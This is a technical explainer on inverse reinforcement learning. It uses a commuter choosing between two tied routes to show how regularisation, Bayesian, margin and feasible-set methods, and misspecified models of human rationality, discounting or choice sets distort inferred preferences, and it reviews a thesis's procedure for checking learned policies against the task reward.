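An analyst can detect this problem by comparing the model with a baseline that has no reward function and predicts each option at its observed frequency. For the commuter who chooses one route nine times out of ten, the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is 0.693 for a model that gives both routes the same reward and 0.325 for the baseline. If a gap of this size persists as more data are collected, the commuter's choices depend on something the features leave out.

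The features may also include one the commuter doesn't care about. If shop B is always both quiet and sunny, the gradients for quiet and sunshine are identical. Starting from zero, each weight stops at 1.10, and the reward function appears to describe someone who cares equally about both. If the analyst lists only sunshine, its weight reaches the full 2.197, even if the commuter cares only about quiet.

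One-hot features avoid leaving anything out by giving every state its own feature. Tripathi used them for the squares of a grid game, but used nine hand-made features for a driving simulation. On the commute, one-hot features give shop B a weight of 1.10 and shop A a weight of −1.10, which reproduces the preference exactly. However, these weights apply only to those two shops. In a new city with a quiet shop C and a loud shop D, there is no data on either shop, so both weights stay at zero and the model predicts an even split. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a reward function based on features can transfer to any setting with the same features.

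When the model uses both kinds of feature and all weights start at zero, the initial gradients are 0.4 for "quiet" and "shop B" and −0.4 for "shop A". The three weights grow in size at the same rate and stop at 0.73, 0.73 and −0.73. They fit the old city perfectly, but only the "quiet" weight of 0.73 carries over to the new one, where the model predicts the quiet shop on 68% of mornings instead of 90%. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour elsewhere should include place features only if the data come from enough places to separate the appeal of quiet from the appeal of one particular shop.

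### When the participant always chooses the same route

If a commuter takes route B every morning, no finite weight fits the data best, so the fitting loop keeps raising the weight. With a step size of 1, the weight is about 4.6 after 100 updates and about 9.2 after 10,000. The reported strength of the preference therefore depends on when the analyst stopped the program.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective, for example

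$$L(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2} w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the commuter who always takes B, the best weight satisfies $1/(1+e^{w}) = \lambda w$. The table compares this commuter with the one who takes B on nine mornings in ten.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | B every morning | B on 9 mornings in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 2.17 |
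| 0 | No limit | 2.197 |

As the penalty weakens, the second commuter's weight approaches 2.197, a value determined by the data. The first commuter's weight has no finite limit, so the analyst's choice of $\lambda$ determines how strong the preference appears. Comparing people across studies with different penalties can even reverse their order. With $\lambda = 0.1$, someone who always takes B gets a weight of 1.63, which is lower than the 2.197 that someone who sometimes takes A gets with no penalty.

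In this formula, $L$ is an average over mornings, so ten B's in a row give the same weight as a thousand. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead treat the penalty as a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before seeing any data, and add its logarithm to the total log-likelihood. With a standard normal prior, this is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 1/n$ for $n$ mornings. The weight is then 1.63 after ten B's, 3.36 after a hundred and 5.25 after a thousand. It grows because more B's provide more evidence against a weak preference, even though the commuter may care no more about quiet than before.

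A penalty on the absolute value, $\lambda |w|$, can remove a weak preference. For someone who takes B on six mornings in ten, the gradient at zero is 0.1, so any $\lambda$ of 0.1 or more holds the weight at exactly zero. The optimiser that Ziebart and colleagues used has this kind of penalising effect. Such a penalty is useful for discarding irrelevant features, but a weight of zero under it is poor evidence that the person is indifferent.

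An analyst should therefore report the penalty along with the weight, and repeat the fit with several penalties. If the weight keeps growing as $\lambda$ shrinks, the data support only a direction and a lower bound.

### What other methods do at a tie

Other IRL methods can produce very different reward functions from the same record. The table shows the weight each method gives to quiet after ten mornings, by the number of mornings the commuter took route B.

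| Method | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, no penalty | 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | No limit |
| Maximum entropy, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Maximum margin, $K = 5$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian, mean ± standard deviation | 0 ± 0.55 | 0.30 ± 0.55 | 1.30 ± 0.62 | 1.71 ± 0.66 |
| Feasible set, optimal participant | 0 only | 0 only | 0 only | Any value from 0 up |

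Maximum-margin methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a clear distance. Lecture slides by Oh set out one version, maximum margin planning. If each wrong route must lose by at least 1, the problem for the commute is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}w^2 + \frac{K}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \zeta_i,$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which trip $i$ falls short of the required margin and $K$ sets how much the shortfalls matter. A trip by route B requires $w + \zeta_i \ge 1$, and a trip by route A requires $\zeta_i \ge 1 + w$. With $K = 5$, six trips out of ten are enough to push the weight to 1, and so are ten out of ten. The method therefore records which route won but not by how much. It also creates preferences, because a coin-tossing commuter's record is usually uneven, and any uneven split over ten mornings produces a weight of 1 or −1.

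*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) describes a related problem with Ng and Russell's original method. The method maximises the gap between the best action and the second best, but in some tasks every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no gap to maximise. The paper calls such tasks pathological, but they are the normal case for someone studying tie-breaking. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, margin methods work very well when one reward function is clearly better than the others. They suit an analyst who already knows that the participant chose deliberately and who wants a program to make the same choice.

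Bayesian IRL returns a distribution over reward functions. The Bayesian row uses a standard normal prior for the weight. After nine B's in ten mornings, the probability that the commuter prefers the loud route is about 1.3%. An even split over ten mornings gives a mean weight of zero with a standard deviation of 0.55, so the commuter could still have a moderate preference either way. After 500 B's in 1,000 mornings, the standard deviation falls to 0.06, and the analyst can conclude that the commuter is close to indifferent. A single fitted weight would be zero for both even splits. Bayesian methods are therefore a good choice for finding out whether a preference exists.

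Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also treat $\beta$ as unknown. Their algorithm repeatedly draws a reward function and a value of $\beta$ from the prior, and tends to keep the pairs that make the demonstrations more probable. On a single commute, the data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the weight, so the estimate of each depends on the prior. In their simulations, the best policy for the estimated reward scored higher on the demonstrator's own reward function than the demonstrator's noisy behaviour did. For the commuter, that policy would be to take route B every day, which is an improvement if the commuter took route A by mistake, but not if they took it because a friend was waiting there.

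A prior that looks neutral can favour one route. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show this for a common prior, under which each step's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Suppose two paths lead from shop B to work and only one leads from shop A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the route through shop B is better with probability 61% before the commuter has made any trips, because the better of two random paths tends to beat a single random path. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make every deterministic policy equally likely, which reduces this probability to 50%.

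### Keeping every compatible reward

Feasible-set methods describe all the reward functions under which the demonstrations are optimal, rather than choosing one. If the commuter always takes B and is optimal, the set contains every weight on quiet from zero up, so tied choices alone can't establish a preference for quiet.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to people who make mistakes. The analyst sets a limit on how much return each demonstrator's behaviour could be losing, and the method keeps the rewards that respect all these limits. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the commuter takes B 90% of the time. If quiet is worth $w > 0$, the occasional trips by A lose $0.1w$ on average, so $w$ can be at most 0.5. If the commuter dislikes quiet, the trips by B lose $0.9|w|$, so $w$ can't be below −0.056. Doubling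 the limit doubles both bounds. The analyst needs some basis for the limit, which is hard to find because the loss is measured by the participant's own reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and that it shrinks when a new demonstrator goes somewhere new and the declared limit is tight enough. An analyst can similarly narrow the commuter's set by varying the cost of route B. If an optimal commuter always takes B when it costs 1 extra and never when it costs 3 extra, the weight is between 1 and 3. This rules out zero, so the analyst has established a preference without assuming a formula for random errors. Feasible sets are most useful for conclusions like this, which hold for every compatible reward.

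A program that has to act needs a single policy. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver that accepts any reward in the set may return a constant one, depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule. Lazzati and Metelli divide the existing methods for choosing a policy into three groups. Suppose an optimal commuter always took B in the old city, the analyst limits the weight to between 0 and 1, and the quiet route in a new city carries an extra penalty of 0.3.

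- Best-case methods take any reward in the set. A weight of 0 sends the commuter to the loud shop, and a weight of 1 sends them to the quiet one.
- Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss. Here that means taking the quiet route on 70% of mornings, which never loses more than 0.21 on average.
- On-average methods minimise the average loss over the set. If all weights are equally likely, this means always taking the quiet route.

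Lazzati and Metelli's own method belongs to the last group. Return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. They call this average reward the centroid and derive formulas for it under the optimal, Boltzmann and entropy models, using their own priors instead of a flat one. Kim and colleagues use a related idea to choose from their feasible set.

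In the example, the centroid is a weight of 0.5, which implies a definite liking for quiet, although the data are equally compatible with a habit and no liking for quiet. Its size also depends on the limit the analyst imposed. If the weight could be at most 0.5, the centroid would be 0.25 and the program would choose the loud route. Under the Boltzmann and entropy models, every reward compatible with the nine-to-one record puts route B ahead by the same 2.197, and so does their average. A centroid is a reasonable guide when a program must act in a new city and the analyst can't collect more data, but under the optimality model its size doesn't measure how much the commuter likes quiet.

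## How wrong assumptions about the participant distort the preference

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm relies on a model of how the participant chooses. If that model is wrong, the error ends up in the recovered reward, where it can look like a preference.

Wrong assumptions about the participant are especially misleading when two options are tied. For example, a slightly awkward turn on the way to shop A, which the model leaves out, might add 0.5 to the log-odds of taking route B. With $\beta = 1$, if B is worth 5 more than the alternative, its share of mornings rises from 99.3% to 99.6%, and the analyst estimates a difference of 5.5 instead of 5. If the routes are tied, B's share rises from 50% to 62%, and the same error of 0.5 leads the analyst to find a preference in someone who has none.

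### Other reasons to keep choosing route B

A commuter who takes route B nearly every morning may choose it because it is quiet, but several other explanations fit the same record. The analyst can distinguish most of them from a liking for quiet by asking a question or changing the task.

| Why the commuter takes B | How this would show |
|---|---|
| Likes quiet | Choices follow the quiet if it moves to shop A, and fall off as B becomes more costly |
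| Habit | Choices stay the same when B becomes more costly |
| B is easier to steer | On assigned trips, the commuter is slower or makes more errors on A |
| Wrongly believes that A is closed | Choices change after a visit to A |
| Never noticed A | The commuter doesn't mention A when asked to list the routes, and may start using it once someone points it out |
| Still learning the task | Early choices differ from late ones, or the route tried first predicts the later choices |

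According to Rawat and Rust, economists and IRL researchers both infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. If an analyst in either field is wrong about those beliefs, the inferred preferences will be wrong too.

The beliefs may be wrong because of temperament and not just ignorance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated optimists, who overestimate the probability of good outcomes:

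$$\tilde{\tau}(s' \mid s,a) \propto \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp\big(\kappa\,(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s'))\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the true transition function, $\tilde{\tau}$ is what the person believes, $V$ is the value of the next state, and $\kappa$ is the degree of optimism, which is negative for a pessimist. If the routes are tied at 10, suppose shop A always has a coffee worth 1, while shop B has one worth 2 but sells out on half of all mornings. With $\kappa = 1$, an optimist believes that B has coffee on $e^2/(e^2+1) = 88\%$ of mornings and so expects 1.76 from B. An analyst who assumes accurate beliefs will infer a preference for B worth 0.76. A pessimist with $\kappa = -1$ will appear to dislike B by the same amount. Asking the commuter how often B sells out would expose both mistakes.

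### Options the participant never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

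A person's choice set is the set of options they choose from, and the denominator of the Boltzmann formula has one term for each option. If the commuter knows only route B, the formula gives B a probability of 1 whatever the commuter's reward function is. Ten trips by B are then no evidence about the commuter's preference for quiet, so an analyst's standard normal prior should keep its mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. An analyst who wrongly includes route A in the choice set gets a posterior mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation of 0.66.

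A wrong assumption about which options the participant was choosing between can even reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a commuter likes quiet but knows only two shops, one loud and one even louder, and always goes to the less loud one. If the analyst thinks the choice was between that shop and a quiet one, the commuter appears to dislike quiet.

Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of choice-set error on simulated people crossing four grids with patches of lava. Each person demonstrated the best path in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its path. At a tie, though, even a small shift can change which route is best. In the worst errors, as in the case of the two loud shops, the person didn't know about the best option, and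 each choice set contained options that the other lacked. These errors could produce ten times as much regret as the worst cases of the most similar kinds of error.

In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It interpreted the person's long walk through lava as a rejection of the safer path, and the regret was 0.666.

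Some choice-set errors cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the situation with the person's and robot's sets swapped is equally likely. Any harm in one situation is then matched by an equal gain in the other. This is little help to an analyst who has made one particular mistake about one commuter. The mistake is obvious if the commuter takes a route missing from the analyst's list. The simplest precaution against less obvious mistakes is to show participants every route before recording their choices.

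### Participants who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that a participant's policy stays the same throughout the demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even research on uncertain or biased people has made this assumption.

Learning can create a lasting lean toward one of two tied options. A newcomer might expect a return of 0 from both routes and replace that estimate with 10 after trying one. On the first morning they choose at random. If they take B, their estimates become 10 for B and 0 for A, and with $\beta = 1$ they will take B on each later morning with a probability of 99.995%. Nearly half of such newcomers will take B on all of the first ten mornings, and nearly half will take A on all ten, although all of them would value the routes equally if they had tried both.

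Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured the effect of ignoring a demonstrator's learning in a simulated grid of 25 squares. The algorithm started by giving each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4%. When it treated a learning demonstrator as someone with a fixed policy, the probability of the correct function had barely risen after 181 trajectories. The earliest trajectories were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. But practice alone won't help the newcomer who never tries route A, so the practice trips have to include both routes.

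An analyst who models the learning can also get information from it. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, either of two actions leads to an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to favour one action, so an analyst can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. But if someone still learning repeats an action after getting an apple and switches after getting a banana, the analyst can infer that they like apples. Similarly, a commuter's reaction to a first visit to the loud shop may be more informative than their settled routine. Giles and Chan found that modelling the person as learning was usually enough, even if the model got the details of how they learned wrong. However, all their demonstrators were simulated, and real people may learn in ways that none of these models describe.

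### How badly a small modelling error can mislead

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a slightly wrong model of a person can produce a reward function that is more than slightly wrong. This matters because no model of a person will be exactly right.

In their framework, the analyst assumes a behavioural model $f$, while the participant behaves according to $g$. With unlimited data, the analyst therefore observes the policy $g(R_H)$ and chooses a recovered reward that satisfies

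$$f(\hat{R}) = g(R_H).$$

The main requirement for $f$ to be $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ is that $\hat{R}$ always lies within $\varepsilon$ of $R_H$. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance, which is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

Their Theorem 3 concerns continuous models, in which a small change in the reward function causes only a small change in the policy. The Boltzmann and entropy models are both continuous. For any such model $f$, any $\delta > 0$ and any $\varepsilon < 1$, there are reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ with

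$$\lVert f(R_1) - f(R_2)\rVert < \delta \quad\text{but}\quad d(R_1,R_2) > \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance. In other words, two people can behave almost identically and have almost opposite preferences, so no continuous model can guarantee a small reward error when the policy is slightly off.

When two routes are nearly tied, commuters with opposite preferences behave almost identically. With $\beta = 1$, a commuter who values quiet at 0.01 takes route B on 50.25% of mornings, and one who values it at −0.01 takes it on 49.75%. If these are the only two routes, the commuters' reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders. Reducing the 95% margin of error on B's share to 0.25 percentage points would take about 150,000 mornings, and an awkward turn could easily change that share by more than 0.25 points.

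Excluding very small reward functions doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still holds if all reward functions have the same fixed size. Both commuters receive 1 for coffee and 10 for reaching work, so their reward functions aren't small. But these rewards are the same on either route, so only the tiny value of quiet affects the choice.

Theorem 3 is consistent with an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), which reports that the Boltzmann model is robust to at least moderate misspecification, the optimality model is highly sensitive, and the entropy model lies in between. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of robustness to every small error, and a model can lack that guarantee but still be robust to many particular errors. The optimality model isn't continuous, so the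 theorem doesn't cover it. Even when that model is correct, it can't guarantee a very small STARC distance, because it doesn't determine the full ranking of policies.

An analyst usually has to assume the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Theorems 4 and 5 show that if either is wrong by any amount, none of the three standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. Theorem 4 requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next.

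Potential shaping explains the result for discount factors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, giving shop B a potential of $x$ leaves the return of route B unchanged. If someone evaluates the same shaped reward function with $\gamma = 0.8$, route B gains

$$0.9x - 0.8x = 0.1x.$$

With $x = 10$, B is ahead by 1, and with $x = 1{,}000$ it is ahead by 100. The data can't determine $x$, so the error has no limit. This is true even if the second discount factor is closer to 0.9, because a larger $x$ makes up for the smaller gap.

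Skalse and Abate illustrate wrong assumptions about transition probabilities with a slippery grid, where a person who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. A person whose reward is −1 for the straight step and 2 for either diagonal step gets an average of 1 for trying to go right, so they behave just like someone whose reward is 1 for any step to the right. On a grid without slipping, the first person would avoid going right and the second would seek it out, so an analyst who is wrong about whether the grid is slippery could get the preference backwards.

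### What a narrower class of rewards restores

These are worst-case results, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the model works well for almost all others. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the analysis to reward functions that are plausible for the person. If the true reward function is in this narrower class with 95% probability, and the model is robust within the class, the recovered reward is close to the true one with at least 95% probability.

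For the commuter, the analyst might assume that the reward function is the known task reward plus a fixed amount for quiet. This rules out the large potentials that made the discount error unlimited. The analyst could also assume that anyone who cares about quiet gives it a value of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. With $\beta = 1$, people who like quiet would then take route B on at least 62% of mornings, and people who dislike it would do so on at most 38%. An unmodelled influence that shifted the choices by less than 12 percentage points couldn't make a liking look like a dislike, although it could still make an indifferent person seem to have a preference.

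The restriction is useful only if it is true. Someone who values quiet at 0.1 falls outside the narrower class, so an analyst who assumes that class will either miss the preference or exaggerate it.

### A wrong discount factor

Even with a known task reward, a wrong discount factor can create a preference. Let route A pay 10 after three steps and route B pay 11 after four. If $\gamma = 10/11$, the routes are tied because

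$$11\gamma^4 = 11 \times \tfrac{10}{11} \times \gamma^3 = 10\gamma^3.$$

A participant who discounts at this rate and has no other preference will take each route half the time. An analyst who assumes $\gamma = 0.95$ calculates returns of 8.57 for A and 8.96 for B, a difference of 0.39 in B's favor. To explain the even split, the analyst has to conclude that the participant dislikes B by the same amount. The table shows what the same choices would imply under other assumptions.

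| Assumed $\gamma$ | Return of A | Return of B | Apparent preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.14 | 5.74 | 0.40 |
| 10/11 | 7.51 | 7.51 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 7.79 | 7.88 | −0.09 |
| 0.95 | 8.57 | 8.96 | −0.39 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | −1.00 |

Because the task reward is fixed, a small error in $\gamma$ now produces only a small error in the inferred preference. At a tie, however, a small error is enough to determine the sign of that preference.

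A task designer can also make the opposite mistake, calculating the tie with $\gamma = 10/11$ when the participants, who are playing a short game, don't discount at all. B is then worth 1 more to them, so with $\beta = 1$ they choose it 73% of the time. The analyst reports a tie-breaking preference although the participants were only trying to maximise their score.

Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. It is also unclear whether their theorem extends to people with hyperbolic discounting, who discount steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. It is safer to design ties that don't depend on the discount factor. Routes that give the same rewards at the same steps, as on the original commute, are tied whatever discount factor the participant uses.

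### A wrong inverse temperature

Errors in $\beta$ seem harmless by comparison. In the Boltzmann and entropy models, behaviour depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the reward function. If a participant's inverse temperature is $\beta$ and the analyst assumes $\beta'$, the recovered reward is therefore

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\beta}{\beta'}\,R_H,$$

apart from changes that don't affect behaviour. If routes A and B are worth 10 and 12.2 to a commuter with $\beta = 1$, an analyst who assumes $\beta = 5$ may recover 2 and 2.44. The ranking of policies is the same, and Skalse and Abate count both models as robust to any error of this kind. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about the entropy model, provided that the rescaled reward stays within the size limit set for the algorithm. A penalty on large weights can also interfere with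 the rescaling.

The error does matter if the analyst holds the task reward fixed and learns only the preference, because only the preference estimate can then change to fit the choices. For the commuter who chooses route B nine times in ten, the estimated strength of the preference is 2.20 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.44 at $\beta = 5$. In a city where the quiet route has a task reward 1 lower, a planner would send the commuter along it if it used the higher estimate, but not the lower one.

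Researchers often set $\beta$ to 1 or another convenient value. Ghosal and colleagues compared this default with a value estimated from the person's behaviour. In their simulations, overestimating $\beta$ was worse than underestimating it, because the algorithm treated slips as deliberate choices and assigned high confidence to the wrong reward function. They recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

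This advice doesn't carry over directly to a tie-breaking preference measured against a fixed task reward. Assuming too low a $\beta$ then makes the preference look stronger than it is, and a program might give up too much of the task to satisfy it. The preference looks too weak if the assumed $\beta$ is too high. An analyst who can't estimate $\beta$ should therefore report the preference's strength, in units of task reward, for a range of $\beta$ values.

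To estimate $\beta$, Ghosal and colleagues propose a calibration step in which the participant first pursues a reward function chosen by the analyst, so any mistakes show how noisy the person's choices are. For example, the commuter might play several rounds for points, choosing between equally quiet routes. If they take a route worth 1 more point 99.3% of the time, $\beta$ is about 5, and quiet is worth about 0.44 units of reward to them.

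In a study of seven people using deliberately slippery controls, rewards learned from demonstrations were better with a calibrated $\beta$ than with the default of 1. Calibration made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. So $\beta$ depends on the task as well as the person. Participants may take more care when points are at stake than when two routes earn the same, in which case the calibrated value would be too high for the tie. Varying the reward for route B avoids this problem because $\beta$ and how much reward a person would give up for their preferred route are then estimated from the same kind of choice.

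A fitted $\beta$ can also compensate for some systematic biases. In the simulations, it improved the results for short-sighted people and for those who cared mostly about the best moment of an experience, but not for optimists. An algorithm given the exact bias often did much better than one that only adjusted $\beta$.

When several people provide demonstrations, giving each of them a separate $\beta$ is not always enough to recover a suitable reward. Kim and colleagues prove this by constructing data from which their feasible-set method recovers suitable rewards almost exactly, while the error of the maximum entropy estimate stays above a fixed size. They explain that methods like maximum entropy tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, even when it isn't the best thing to do.

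### Can simplicity separate preferences from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an analyst can't learn the behavioural model and the reward function together by choosing the simplest combination that fits. An analyst who doubts every behavioural model might try this.

A planner is the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases. Behaviour is evidence only about the planner and the reward function in combination, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, three very simple combinations each explain a commuter who takes route B every morning.

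| Planner | Reward for B minus reward for A |
|---|---|
| Takes the route with the higher reward | 1 |
| Takes the route with the lower reward | −1 |
| Takes B whatever the rewards are | 0 |

More data can't distinguish a planner and reward function from their opposites, because reversing both leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. A machine that acts on the wrong combination can serve the person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Without an assumption about the planner, that reward function might be the person's own.

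Choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem, even though an account of someone who perversely does the opposite of what they want sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. "Takes B whatever the rewards are" adds almost nothing to that description. A realistic account of someone's likes and biases is longer, and reversing its signs adds only a few characters. A preference for short programs therefore favours the account in which rewards don't affect the choice, and it hardly distinguishes liking quiet from hating it.

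The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the realistic account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that the argument holds for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. But an analyst who picked a language to favour the realistic account would already be assuming what a realistic account looks like.

For tie-breaking, the empty account is often a serious possibility, since it describes a person with a habit. Even a test with varied costs doesn't strictly rule it out. If the commuter gives up route B once it costs more than 2 extra, this could be described as a habit of taking B unless the extra cost exceeds 2. Most people would call that a preference, but they would be relying on an idea of how habits work that doesn't come from the commuter's record.

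Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. A modest one is that people choose options they value more at least as often as options they value less. This rules out the commuter who hates quiet but always seeks it, though it still allows for habit.

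Researchers can also build known biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. With calibration, researchers can study the planner while the reward function is known, but they then have to assume that the person chooses the same way when following their own wishes.

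Measuring beliefs removes another source of doubt. If the commuter reports that shop A is closed half the time, the analyst can use that figure instead of the true frequency, and any remaining tendency to choose B is better evidence of a preference. This only works if the commuter reports their beliefs accurately and acts on them.

Combining different kinds of feedback can help because they tend to go wrong in different ways. Awkward controls affect how someone steers but not how they answer a question, and a habit of turning right shouldn't affect a choice between two written descriptions. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that demonstrations gave more information about people who chose very consistently, while comparisons gave more about people who made many mistakes. If a commuter takes route B, says they prefer it, and picks the quieter route again when it is in a different place,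 a preference for quiet explains all three observations. Without that preference, each observation needs a separate mistake to explain it. But answers to questions are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. To treat the answers as evidence, the analyst has to assume that people usually know what they like and say so.

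## Checking the learned behaviour against the task reward

Before a program plans trips with a reward function learned from the commuter, someone should check that its plans will still get the commuter to work with a coffee. Tripathi's thesis describes a procedure for this, which scores behaviour by the task reward, $R$, to find out whether a robot can safely adapt to a participant.

### Tripathi's procedure

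The procedure has five steps.

1. Learn an optimal policy for the task reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Recover $\hat{R}$ from the participant's demonstrations with maximum entropy IRL.
3. Learn a policy that is optimal for $\hat{R}$, and treat it as the participant's policy.
4. Run both policies many times, and score every run by $R$.
5. Set a risk threshold, $\delta$, from the optimal policy's scores, and accept the participant's policy where its scores lie above $\delta$.

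Step 5 relies on the environment being random, so that even the optimal policy has some bad runs. Tripathi describes $\delta$ as the worst-case performance of the best policy. In practice, she sets the threshold at the lowest return among the best 95% of the optimal policy's runs. The reasoning seems to be that a participant's run is not concerning if the optimal policy sometimes does equally badly.

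The thesis also uses $\delta$ for the extra length of the detour to shop B and for the largest acceptable drop below the optimal policy's expected return. Both are amounts of lost return, but here $\delta$ always means a level of return, as in step 5.

Step 3 replaces the participant with an optimiser. The commuter takes route B on nine mornings in ten, but a policy optimal for $\hat{R}$ takes it every morning. If the detour to B lowers the task reward from 10 to 9, the commuter averages 9.1 and the learned policy averages 9. It makes sense to test the learned policy if a robot will follow it, but its score differs slightly from the participant's.

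### Five demonstrated behaviours

Tripathi tried the procedure in two environments. The first is a game on a 5×5 grid, where the reward is +20 for reaching the goal and −3 for hitting a bomb. Either event ends the game. A bonus of +1 lies in a gap between walls, the squares in the first row are lava with a reward of −1 each, and every step carries a small penalty. The best policy collects the bonus and reaches the goal in as few steps as possible.

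The second environment simulates a three-lane highway. The driver can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and earns +10 for lasting 30 time steps without a collision. The task also rewards a suitable speed, a safe distance from other cars and few lane changes. Tripathi recorded demonstrations by steering the car with a keyboard, then fitted a reward with nine features: six distances to neighbouring cars, speed, heading and collisions.

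| Demonstrated behaviour | Returns compared with the optimal policy's | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: reaches the goal but misses the bonus | Within the bounds | Acceptable |
| Grid: hits the bomb | Outside the bounds | Unacceptable |
| Grid: takes a longer path, and sometimes gets both rewards | Partial overlap | Acceptable in part |
| Highway: crashes | Outside the bounds | Unacceptable |
| Highway: finishes without crashing, but not always safely | Partial overlap | Acceptable in part |

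Where the returns overlapped only partly, Tripathi kept only the runs that fell within the bounds and learned a new policy from them. In the grid game, a map of the squares visited shows the new policy avoiding a risky path around the bomb. She reports that the new highway policy also avoided risky behaviour. However, the thesis describes the two drivers inconsistently. The experiments chapter describes the driver who crashes as the one who speeds and overtakes, while the results chapter calls the driver who finishes "aggressive".

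The procedure therefore detected plainly bad behaviour, which is a reasonable first test. But Tripathi reports no study with participants and generated the demonstrations herself to represent different kinds of user, so nobody knows how often real people's preferences would pass. She also gives no numerical rule for partial overlap, such as the share of runs that must lie within the bounds for a policy to be acceptable.

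A more basic gap is that none of the five behaviours involves a tie. The first grid player gives up the bonus, the third wastes steps, and the others crash or take risks. So the procedure was not tested on someone who kept choosing one of two equally good routes, although the thesis sets out to evaluate this kind of preference.

### What the threshold measures

To see how the threshold treats a preference with a known cost, suppose that the optimal policy's returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The participant's policy has the same spread but loses $c$ on average. If the worst 5% of the optimal policy's runs fall below the threshold, then

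$$\delta = 10 - 1.645\,\sigma.$$

The participant's returns have a mean of $10 - c$, so the share of them above $\delta$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(10 - c) - \delta}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \frac{c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The cost of the preference matters only in proportion to the randomness of the environment.

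| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Threshold $\delta$ | Pass at $c = 0$ | Pass at $c = 1$ | Pass at $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.71 | 95% | 87% | 56% |
| 1 | 8.36 | 95% | 74% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 9.67 | 95% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |

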